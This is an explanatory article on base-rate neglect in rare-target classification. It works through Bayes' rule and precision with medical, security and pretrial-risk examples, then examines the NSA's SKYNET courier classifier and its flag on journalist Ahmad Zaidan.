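# Base-rate neglect when highly accurate classifiers search for rare targets

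## How an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy, is the mistake of judging what a test result means from the test's accuracy while giving too little weight to how rare its target is. Suppose a medical test gives the right answer for 99% of ill people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the illness. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the ill people who do. Someone who neglects the base rate might put the chance at 99%.

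The same arithmetic applies to any search of a large group for a few of its members, such as screening patients for cancer, detecting intruders on a computer network, or vetting staff for spies. Software has greatly lowered the cost of such searches, but when a program scores everyone in a country, its error rate applies to the whole population.

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, for telling the members of some group apart from everyone else. Here the group is rare. Its members are called targets, and the base rate is the share of targets among the people searched. Most classifiers give each person a score, and whoever runs the search picks a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it. A flag on a non-target is a false alarm.

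Two rates describe how well a classifier performs. Sensitivity is the share of targets it flags, and the false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of non-targets it flags. The miss rate is the share of targets it doesn't flag, and specificity is the share of non-targets it doesn't flag. A developer measures these rates by running the classifier on people whose status is already known. Someone who receives a flag on a person whose status is unknown needs the classifier's precision, which is the share of flags that fall on targets. Doctors call this the positive predictive value. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier, so a developer can't give a single figure that applies to every population.

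### One million people, 100 targets

*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, uses the example of a city of one million people with 100 targets among them, a base rate of 0.01%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 99 of the 100 targets. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, all of them false alarms.

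| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

So the classifier raises 10,098 flags and 99 of them are correct. Its precision is 0.98%, or one correct flag in 102.

The classifier is still 99% accurate, since it sorted 990,000 of the million people correctly. But when nearly everyone is a non-target, overall accuracy mostly measures how well the classifier handles non-targets. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 999,900 people, an accuracy of 99.99%, but would find none of the 100 targets. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes this point about classifiers that always predict the common outcome, and recommends using precision to identify them.

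### Bayes' rule, in counts and in odds

The counts turn into a general rule with very little algebra. The number of correct flags is the population times the base rate times the sensitivity. The number of false alarms is the population times the share of non-targets times the false alarm rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and the population cancels:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

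This is Bayes' rule. Population size cancels out, so a classifier has the same precision in a search of ten thousand people as in a search of ten million if the base rate is the same, but the larger search produces a thousand times as many false alarms.

Odds give a simpler version. The odds that a person is a target are the number of targets set against the number of non-targets. In the city they start at 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Among flagged people they are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The flag has multiplied the odds by 99, because the classifier flags 99% of targets and only 1% of non-targets. In general:

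odds after a flag = odds before it × sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate

Dividing sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives what statisticians call the flag's likelihood ratio. Precision is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 1 to 101 mean that one in every 102 flagged people is a target.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades, derived the same rule from head counts and called it the factor principle. His example was a man who died in his bed. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, two thirds of those men die in bed, and a quarter of all other men do. The odds on heart failure start at 1 to 4. Dying in bed multiplies them by two thirds over a quarter, or 8/3, and they end at 2 to 3. (Turing added that his facts were no doubt hopelessly inaccurate.)

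The odds form has the advantage of separating the classifier's likelihood ratio from the starting odds, which depend on where the classifier is used. Nobody needs to know both until a flag arrives. In *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, Szolovits (1999) addressed developers of intrusion detectors who wanted each alarm to carry a "certainty" score. He argued that developers cannot honestly supply such a score because they don't know where customers will install the detector. His example was a detector with a likelihood ratio of 100. On the home computer of a student with a slow dial-up connection, where the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance of a real intrusion. On a computer of the university's IT staff just after hackers have threatened to bring the system down, when the chance of an attack is one in three,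 the same alarm means a 98% chance.

The other advantage is that we can include each new piece of evidence by multiplying again. Turing took logarithms so that codebreakers could add instead of multiply. His unit was the deciban, and ten decibans make a factor of ten. A resident of the city picked at random starts 40 decibans below even odds. A flag is worth 20 decibans, so it leaves that resident 20 below. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would bring the odds to about even if it were independent of the flag, meaning that a non-target who sets off one is no more likely than any other non-target to set off the other. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of lecture slides for psychologists, says tests are rarely both independent and valid.

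Most people think in percentages rather than odds. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, written for laboratory doctors, calls converting between the two inconvenient and at one point states the rule as if the likelihood ratio multiplied the probability itself. This shortcut is harmless for rare targets. With a base rate of 0.01% and a likelihood ratio of 99, it gives 0.99%, while the correct probability is 0.98%. With a base rate of 10%, it would give an impossible probability of 990%.

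### The same classifier at different base rates

Suppose the classifier keeps its 99% sensitivity and 1% false alarm rate, and only the number of targets in the million changes.

| Base rate | Targets | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
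| One in a million | 1 | about 1 | about 10,000 | 0.01% |

Every row of the table has nine or ten thousand false alarms, because most of the million people are non-targets at every base rate shown. The number of correct flags falls with the number of targets, and at the bottom of the table each tenfold fall in the base rate cuts precision almost tenfold. An office that received these flags would have about the same number of mistaken ones to work through in each of the last four cases, but fewer and fewer correct ones.

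*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, compares two uses of a polygraph test set to catch half of all liars. The test has a precision of 81% among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, but only 0.4% in a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a serious security risk. The Council calculated these figures from an assumed level of accuracy and a deliberately simple statistical model. It warned against taking the exact figures literally, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold under any plausible model. In its calculations, the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or threshold. The Council concluded that a polygraph's usefulness in a criminal investigation is not evidence that it is fit for screening staff.

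A high false alarm rate can cause this problem even when the target is not very rare. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* examines an AI system that looks for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in heart traces. Its sensitivity is 79% and its false alarm rate is 20.5%. In a study population where 8.4% of people had the disorder, 1,000 tests would give about 66 correct positives and 188 false ones, so roughly three in four positives would be wrong.

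These comparisons assume that a classifier's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same in a new population. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on how to evaluate diagnostic tests, points out that this is true only if nothing affects the result except whether someone is a target. In practice, other things often do. For example, a group of people who already look suspicious may contain many non-targets who resemble targets, and the classifier's false alarm rate will then be higher than it was among the general public. The table shows the effect of changing the base rate alone, so a particular classifier may perform differently in a new population.

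### The break-even rule

At what point does a flag become more likely right than wrong? Half the flags are correct when the correct flags and the false alarms are equal in number, that is, when base rate × sensitivity equals (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate. Rearranged, this gives the false alarm rate at which a search breaks even:

break-even false alarm rate = sensitivity × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

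In the city, that limit is 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.0099%, which is one false alarm for every 10,100 non-targets. The classifier in the example makes about a hundred times as many. When targets are rare and sensitivity is high, the rule is roughly that the false alarm rate must be no higher than the base rate. If one person in a million is a target, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one person in a million.

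Someone may want a precision other than one half. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general condition. To reach a precision of at least p at a base rate of b, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least

(p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − b) ÷ b)

At a base rate of 1%, a classifier needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50% precision, and Pollanen calls this the 99-to-1 rule. To reach 90% precision, it needs a ratio of 891. At the city's base rate of 0.01%, it needs a ratio of 9,999 for 50% precision and about 90,000 for 90%.

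Pollanen studies the software that American courts use to advise judges on whom to hold before trial, where the likelihood ratios are far below these. For COMPAS, one of the best-known such tools, he estimated a ratio of 4.3 from the records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The tool gave a "high risk" label to 39.6% of those whom the police later arrested again for violence and to 9.2% of the rest. Although violent re-arrest was fairly common in those records, at 17.3%, only 47% of the labels were correct. At a base rate of 3%, which is typical of violent re-arrest before trial, the same ratio would make only 12% of them correct. One county's data can't represent every tool in use, and re-arrest is an imperfect record of who committed violence. But the estimated ratio is far below the 32 needed for half the labels to be correct at that 3% base rate.

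A developer cannot close the gap by rescaling the scores either. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order, such as converting raw scores into well-calibrated probabilities, does not change the likelihood ratio at each threshold. The rescaled scores may be more accurate as probabilities, but the classifier is no better at telling targets from non-targets.

### Why the false alarm rate matters most

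A developer can improve precision by raising sensitivity or cutting the false alarm rate. In the city, raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% adds one correct flag to the 99 and moves precision from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alarms and raises precision to 9%. A further tenfold cut, to 0.01%, raises it to just under 50%, and another raises it to 91%. Cuts beyond that add less because precision cannot exceed 100%.

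In the odds form of Bayes' rule, sensitivity and the false alarm rate matter equally. Halving the false alarm rate doubles the odds that a flagged person is a target, and so does doubling the sensitivity. An accurate classifier, however, has more room to lower its false alarm rate. A sensitivity of 99% can rise only by a factor of about 1.01 before reaching 100%, while a false alarm rate of 1% can fall by a factor of ten, or a thousand, if the classifier is good enough. But for a classifier that catches only 5% of targets, better sensitivity would improve precision a great deal.

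Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the standard treatment for computer security. Axelsson assumed a small hypothetical network, with figures he considered reasonable for the time. It produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions each touch ten records, so 20 of the million are targets. A detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of the targets at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real even if the detector caught every target, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) judged that the field still lacked a clear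 understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

epicenter.works concludes from its example that the problem "cannot be avoided, even with improved accuracy". As arithmetic this is wrong, as the cuts above show: with a false alarm rate of 0.001%, nine flags in ten would be correct in the very same city. The reasonable version of the claim is that small improvements are nearly worthless. A classifier that goes from 99% to 99.5% on both rates has halved its errors, and about 98 of every 100 flags are still false alarms. Whether anyone can build a classifier a thousand times better for a given kind of target is a question about the evidence that targets leave behind, and Bayes' rule has no bearing on it.

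### The arithmetic and the mistake

Low precision, a property of a search, often occurs alongside base-rate neglect, an error in reasoning, and people tend to confuse the two. An analyst who knows that one flag in 102 is correct and treats each flag accordingly isn't neglecting the base rate, however many false alarms there are. An analyst can also neglect the base rate and still get the right answer. If half the people in a group are targets, the classifier from the city has a precision of exactly 99%, so someone who reads its accuracy as the chance that a flag is correct will be right by luck. Experience with evenly divided groups therefore doesn't teach an analyst that this reading is wrong in uneven ones.

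The mistake is to swap a conditional statement for its reverse, so that "99% of targets get flagged" becomes "99% of those flagged are targets". *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* credits the psychologists Meehl and Rosen with observing in 1955 that their colleagues equated the sensitivity of a clinical sign with its predictive accuracy. A related mistake confuses two failure rates, the share of non-targets that are flagged and the share of flags that are wrong. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), written for astronomers who search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, gives the example of a million radio signals, ten of them artificial, and an algorithm that errs 0.1% of the time. The algorithm wrongly flags 0.1% of natural signals, but about 99% of its detections are wrong, so a careless astronomer would celebrate the first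 detection too soon. This algorithm has the same precision as the city's classifier because its error rate is a tenth as high and its targets are ten times as rare.

Training in machine learning prevents base-rate neglect less than one might hope. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) measured the mistake among students who were learning to build classifiers in an introductory machine-learning course.

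### What a flag with 1% precision is worth

Such a flag is still strong evidence. It raises the chance that a resident of the city is a target from one in 10,000 to one in 102, about a hundredfold increase in the odds. The same flag on a person with an even chance of being a target would raise that chance to 99%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, and only the starting probability differs. A flag that carried no information would fall on targets and non-targets at the same rate, for a likelihood ratio of 1, and would leave the odds unchanged.

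The absence of a flag is also informative. Only one of the 989,902 unflagged people is a target, so their chance of being targets has dropped about a hundredfold, to roughly one in a million. The flagged group contains 99 of the 100 targets but only about 1% of the population.

How to respond to flags when only 1% are correct is a separate question. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that in network security, acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting before responding to signals. In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, Trevethan (2017) argues that predictive values in medical screening need not always be high. That seems right when the response to a flag is mild. If an official could settle each flagged case in the city with ten minutes' work on the files, all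 10,098 cases would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person, and would turn up 99 targets. If the police instead arrested everyone on the list, 9,999 of the arrests would be mistakes.

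## A worked case: the NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records

In June 2012, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, described an experiment in finding al-Qaeda couriers from Pakistani phone records. Their 20 slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), are named after the programme. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them, and the news site The Intercept (2015) published them. The analysts gave both their false alarm rates and the number of phones they scored, so outsiders can estimate how many false alarms such a search would raise. Their best false alarm rate was less than a hundredth of the 1% in the city example, but their targets were almost certainly much rarer too.

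### The question and the data

A courier can lead a pursuer to the people in hiding whose messages he carries. According to The Intercept, the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by tracking a courier through his calling patterns. The NSA's analysts knew which phones a handful of couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders used, and asked whether they could find other phones that "behave similarly".

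The analysts scanned about 55 million selectors, the NSA's word for identifiers that stand in for people, in this case phones or SIM cards. They included every selector that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Afghanistan or Pakistan. They did not use call chaining, a common method that starts from a known suspect's number and follows the calls to and from it. A scan this broad might find a courier who never calls anyone the agency already knows, but it makes the base rate very low. Someone who talks to a known courier may well be a courier too, but if Pakistan had 1,000 courier phones, only one in 55,000 of the scanned selectors would be a target.

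Press accounts differ on what the 55 million figure refers to. The Intercept wrote of 55 million phone records, while Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) described records from about 55 million people. In the slides, the figure is the number of selectors. One selector produces a record for every call, and one person may use several selectors.

The records were metadata, or data about calls rather than what the callers said. In *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative*, McQuillan lists the time and duration of each call, who called whom, and where the user was. A second presentation from 2012, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, names major Pakistani telecom providers as the source of the records but doesn't explain how the NSA got them.

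The analysts used these records to compute 80 features for each selector, each a number summarising one aspect of how someone uses a phone. One feature was the number of different network cells the phone had appeared in, a rough measure of travel, and the couriers scored higher on it than typical Pakistanis. Another was the average number of incoming voice calls a day. The slides don't list all 80, but the analysts described them as measuring "pattern of life, social network, and travel behavior". Nextgov included social media activity among the factors, probably misreading "social network", which here means the people a phone is in contact with.

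The second presentation shows more clearly what the NSA considered suspicious. Its analysts wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also looked for phones that only received calls, phones their owners often switched off, and people who kept swapping SIM cards or handsets. This list describes the wider programme, so it may not match the 80 features exactly.

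Plenty of people with no link to al-Qaeda do some of these things. Lorry drivers and traders travel between the same cities every week, and many people on a tight budget mostly receive calls. The phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist.

Before building a detector, the analysts checked whether the features helped distinguish suspects' phones from ordinary ones. They used hierarchical clustering, in which a program joins the two most similar phones into a group, then the next most similar pair, and so on, without knowing which phones belong to suspects. The al-Qaeda phones mostly ended up near each other. This was encouraging, but the clustering included only a small sample of ordinary phones. Among all 55 million phones, thousands could still resemble a courier's phone more closely than another courier's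 phone does.

### From an average profile to a random forest

The first detector scored each phone by how close it was to the centroid, the mean of every feature across the known couriers' phones. To test the detector, the analysts left out one of seven known couriers' phones at a time, computed the centroid from the rest, and compared the left-out phone's score with those of random Pakistani phones.

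In early experiments, the detector had an equal error rate between 10% and 20%, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the share of targets it misses equals the share of non-targets it wrongly flags. The analysts then tested it on the kind of phones they would actually be scanning, which had appeared in Pakistan but nowhere outside Afghanistan and Pakistan, and did not belong to the United States or its four closest intelligence allies. They reported that performance was "much worse". They didn't explain why, but phones that roam abroad are presumably easier to tell from a courier's than phones that stay in the region. The drop is an example of a problem from the previous section, that a false alarm rate measured on one population may not hold in another.

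An average profile has two weaknesses. First, it may not resemble any courier. If half the couriers travel constantly and make few calls while the other half do the reverse, the average shows moderate travel and moderate calling, which fits many ordinary people. Second, it contains no information about non-targets, so a feature that couriers share with everyone else counts towards the score as much as one that sets them apart, unless someone adjusts the weights.

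The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that learns from examples of both groups. They didn't publish their settings, so the procedure described next is the usual one.

1. The developer collects examples with labels. Here the known couriers' phones served as targets and 100,000 random Pakistani selectors as non-targets.
2. The program draws a random sample of these examples and uses it to grow a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A question might be whether a phone appeared in more than 50 cells in a week. At each branch the program considers a random selection of features and picks the question that best separates targets from non-targets. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, until the groups contain only one kind of phone or are too small to split.
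3. The program repeats this many times with new random samples. The trees come out different, so a quirk that misleads one of them is less likely to mislead most of them.
4. To score a new phone, the program runs it through every tree. In the simplest version, the score is the share of trees that end in "courier".

A tree can pick out combinations of features. It might use the number of calls only for phones that travel a lot, so that frequent travel with few calls counts as suspicious even though neither does alone. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the random forest a good algorithm but objected to the data the NSA had used to train and test it.

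To compare detectors fairly, the analysts set each one's threshold so that it missed half of the known couriers, then measured the share of random phones it wrongly flagged. This false alarm rate was 0.18% for the random forest and 20% for the average profile when it used all the features.

To get more training examples, the analysts searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. These phones did not belong to confirmed couriers. Adding them to the training data lowered the false alarm rate further, to 0.008% at a 50% miss rate.

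The table gives the false alarm rates from the NSA slides and the number of false alarms each would produce among 55 million selectors. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a flag.

| Detector | Training examples | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | False alarms among 55 million | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 50% | 27.5 million | 1 |
| Average profile, outgoing features | Known couriers | 43% | 23.7 million | 1.2 |
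| Average profile, all features | Known couriers | 20% | 11 million | 2.5 |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 278 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6,250 |

The original table appears to list both random forests under "outgoing" features, presumably those that describe the calls and messages a phone sends. If so, it would be wrong to attribute the 0.008% rate to a classifier with 80 features, a figure that comes from the clustering chart.

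### What the rates would mean for 55 million phones

A false alarm rate of 0.18% means that about one phone in 560 is wrongly flagged. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov both apply this rate to the 55 million and get about 99,000 false alarms. The better rate of 0.008%, or one phone in 12,500, gives about 4,400. These numbers barely depend on how many couriers there are.

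Precision depends on how many couriers there were, and the slides contain no estimate of that number, so we can only calculate precision for a range of assumptions. In the table below, "courier phones" means selectors that couriers use. A courier who swaps SIM cards may use several.

| Courier phones among 55 million | Base rate | Correct flags | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
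| 10 | 1 in 5.5 million | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 550,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 55,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

If there were 1,000 courier phones, the better classifier would flag about 4,900 phones, of which about 500 would belong to couriers. If there were 100, it would flag about 4,450, of which about 50 would belong to couriers, which is nearly the same precision as in the city of a million people. The city's classifier had a false alarm rate 125 times as high, but it caught almost twice the share of targets, and the targets were 55 times as common.

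The analysts were looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. That work calls for a small number of trusted people, so 10,000 couriers seems far too many, although counting anyone who carried messages for any armed group would raise the number. This reasoning is too rough to give an estimate. For most of the flags to be correct, there would have to be at least 8,800 courier phones at the 0.008% rate, or about 197,000 at the 0.18% rate.

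The break-even rule gives the same answer from the other direction. With 1,000 courier phones and half of them flagged, the false alarm rate at which half the flags are correct is:

0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 54,999,000 = about 0.0009%, or 1 in 110,000

The better rate is almost nine times this rate, and the 0.18% rate is about 200 times it. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one phone in 990,000, or about 56 phones in the whole search.

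Missing half the targets makes the requirement stricter, because a classifier that caught every courier could raise twice as many false alarms at the same precision. The high miss rate also makes the absence of a flag very weak evidence of innocence. In the city, where the classifier caught 99% of targets, an unflagged person's chance of being a target fell about a hundredfold. Here it would only halve, from one in 55,000 to one in 110,000, and 500 of the 1,000 courier phones would remain among the unflagged millions.

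As in the city example, a rule that flagged nobody would have a higher overall accuracy than the better classifier. With 1,000 courier phones, the rule would be 99.998% accurate and the classifier 99.991%.

These calculations assume that the rates from the test would hold for the full 55 million. They might, because the analysts tried to draw their random phones from the same population. But they estimated the 50% miss rate from a handful of couriers, and even a small error in the false-alarm rate would matter, since a true rate of 0.016% instead of 0.008% would double the false alarms from 4,400 to 8,800.

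### The figure of 15,000

The NSA scored about 55 million selectors, and at the 0.008% rate it would wrongly flag 4,400 of them. Accounts of the case often put the number of people wrongly flagged at 15,000, apparently by applying the rate to the whole population of Pakistan. Nextgov gives that population as about 182 million, and 0.008% of it is about 14,600.

The mistake more than triples the number of false alarms. If there were 1,000 courier phones, precision would appear to be 3% rather than 10%. Comparing the figures of 15,000 and 99,000 for the two classifiers is also misleading, because only the 99,000 is based on the correct 55 million. The added training examples then seem to have cut false alarms by a factor of less than seven, whereas the analysts reported a factor of more than twenty.

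Even 4,400 is a number of selectors, not people. Someone with three SIM cards might receive three of the flags, while a flag on a shared phone could cast suspicion on a whole family. The correction does little to improve the search, however, because most flags would be wrong with either number unless there were thousands of courier phones.

### Did the analysts neglect the base rate?

*Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a post by an academic, attributes SKYNET's mistakes to "nothing more sophisticated than the base-rate fallacy". The calculations above support half of this claim. At any plausible number of couriers, a flag from this classifier would probably be wrong. Someone who took a false alarm rate of 0.008% to mean that a flag was 99.992% certain to be right would be committing that fallacy.

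The slides don't show that anyone at the NSA made this mistake. The analysts never claimed that 99.992% of flagged phones belonged to couriers, and they called their results preliminary. They also ran the classifiers on all 55 million selectors and checked how many of the highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed that nearly every flag was correct.

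The heading of the slide that introduces the random forest describes its false alarm rates for finding couriers as "very low", and the rate on that slide is 0.18%. That is very low compared with the average profile's 20%, but not for a search in which perhaps one phone in 55,000 is a target. The slides give no base rate to judge it by, so a colleague who saw only this one could easily have been misled.

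A classifier with low precision can still be useful. A likelihood ratio of 6,250 is very strong evidence by the standards of most classifiers. If there were 1,000 courier phones, the better random forest would reduce 55 million selectors to a list of 4,900 that included about 500 couriers' phones. An analyst looking for leads might find that list very useful, provided that nobody treated a place on it as proof. The second presentation calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the programme's travel reports. Whether flags ever contributed to decisions about whom to kill is disputed, and the slides don't settle it.

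### What the slides leave out

The 50% miss rate was a common yardstick for comparing detectors. The slides do not indicate that the NSA used the corresponding threshold, or any fixed threshold, in its operations. The analysts looked at the 500 phones with the highest scores, and if no one ever went further down the list, there were at most 500 false alarms. The totals of 4,400 and 99,000 describe what would happen if someone flagged every phone above the test threshold, not how many people the NSA actually flagged or the United States harmed.

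It is also unclear how far the NSA took the classifier beyond the experiment. The second presentation describes SKYNET as a research collaboration among five NSA organisations, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. It lists "courier machine learning models" among the programme's tools, which suggests that the models were part of a larger system. It also includes a report on suspicious phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore in the first four days of November 2011, so at least some of the programme's other tools were running on real records by then. But the presentation doesn't specify which version of the courier model the NSA used, how often analysts consulted it, or what they did with a high score.

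In 2015, the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about SKYNET, including how it used information about the people the programme identified. Popular Science later reported that it was unknown whether the agency had refined its methods, had dropped them or was still using them. No later leak or official statement appears to have answered that question.

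## Defining the target and what a flag will lead to

Counting false alarms requires first deciding who the targets are. For a disease, a later biopsy or blood test can often settle whether a patient has it. An al-Qaeda courier is harder to define. The term could mean a trusted member who carries letters for the group's leaders, but it could also include a reporter who collects a tape from them.

The right definition of a target depends on what will happen to the people flagged. An analyst choosing whose call records to read next could reasonably count anyone in touch with al-Qaeda. An official deciding whom to arrest or kill needs a narrower definition, because some people are in touch with al-Qaeda for lawful reasons. The same flag can therefore be correct for the analyst and a false alarm for the official.

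### The flag on Ahmad Zaidan

Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, probably owned the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA's analysts gave him his own slide, with his photo, a watch-list number and labels describing him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Some later accounts say he scored highest in the whole search, but the analysts' claim covers only phones with that travel history.

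Zaidan had unusual access to al-Qaeda's leaders. According to The Intercept, he interviewed Osama bin Laden in person several times and received some of his recorded messages. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette, and in 2004 someone left another at his office gate. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood. He called it absurd to infer a journalist's affiliation from call logs or sources.

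The labels on the slide almost certainly did not come from the classifier, which produces only a score. The watch-list number came from the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, a US government database of over a million names of people suspected of links to terrorism. The Intercept inferred that the government had a file on Zaidan before SKYNET picked out his phone. The analysts included no evidence for the labels, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain them.

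If the analysts saw the high score as confirming the file, they may have counted the same evidence twice. Zaidan's reporting took him to places where al-Qaeda operated and put him in touch with its members, which could explain both why he was on a watch list and why his phone moved like a courier's. If so, the watch listing and the phone's movements are not independent evidence, and the score adds little to the file.

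### One flag, three definitions

| Who counts as a target | Does Zaidan qualify? | Verdict on the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose phone moves like a courier's | Yes, according to the classifier | Correct |
| Anyone in contact with al-Qaeda | Yes, through his interviews and the tapes | Correct |
| Members of al-Qaeda | He denies it, and the label came with no evidence | False alarm, on the public evidence |

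Some of the analysts' wording fits the definition based on movement. They wrote that they were looking for "different people using phones in similar ways", and reported finding selectors with "courier-like" travel patterns. But if moving like a courier just means getting a high score, no flag can be a false alarm. To make the definition testable, someone would have to judge whether a phone moved like a courier's without seeing its score, perhaps by comparing the travel histories of flagged and unflagged phones, and even that would only establish how the phones moved.

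The public argument was mostly about the other two definitions. Writing in Ars Technica in 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup called the result bizarre and criticised the analysts for presenting it as a success. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that it was a success. He argued that the classifier's job was to find people with close links to al-Qaeda who might be carrying useful intelligence, and that a reporter who had met bin Laden was the sort of person the NSA would want it to find. Bin Laden himself warned in a letter from May 2010, quoted by The Intercept, that someone might be monitoring journalists, especially Zaidan, without their knowledge, and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting.

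The analysts were looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's leaders, not for everyone in contact with those leaders. They trained the classifier on such couriers' phones and deliberately avoided tracing calls from known suspects. Robbins is right that Zaidan's contacts would interest anyone hunting the leaders, but we know about those contacts from his journalism, so they are no evidence that the other high scorers had contacts too. Robbins also chose his definition of the target after seeing whom the classifier had flagged, and almost any flag could be defended that way.

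The public evidence that Zaidan was a member of al-Qaeda is weak. Peter Bergen, who has written several books on al-Qaeda and had known Zaidan for well over a decade, called him a first-class journalist. In a letter from August 2010, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary but to stay out of the details of how he ran it. The Intercept concluded from such letters that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist it felt comfortable dealing with. The government may have had other evidence, but it has never produced any.

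A definition based on membership also needs a date, because people join and leave organisations. *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch* (Eyon, 2026) names the Syrian president's media adviser as Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, apparently the same man. His present job is no evidence either way about whether he belonged to al-Qaeda in June 2012.

The choice of definition changes the error rates of the whole search as well as the verdict on one man. Suppose again that there were 1,000 courier phones, so the better random forest would flag about 4,900 phones, 500 of them correctly. Suppose also that another 49,000 phones belonged to people such as relatives, shopkeepers and reporters, who were in contact with al-Qaeda for other reasons, and that 1,000 of those phones were among the 4,900 flagged. These extra numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of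 widening the definition.

| Who counts as a target | Target phones | Correct flags | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 50% |
| Anyone in contact with al-Qaeda | 50,000 | 1,500 | 31% | 3% |

The classifier and its list of flagged phones are the same in both rows. Widening the definition triples the precision, but the classifier now misses nearly all the targets. Quoting the 31% precision alongside the 50% sensitivity would make the search look better than it is under either definition.

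The analysts used yet another definition of the target when they checked their results. They found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already tasked, meaning that an agency had already chosen them for surveillance, and took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". According to The Intercept, the visible part of that list includes supposed affiliates of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The NSA may have had good reasons to watch all of them, but if a Pakistani intelligence officer counts as a success, the target has changed from couriers to anyone who already interests the agency.

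### Behaving like a courier without being one

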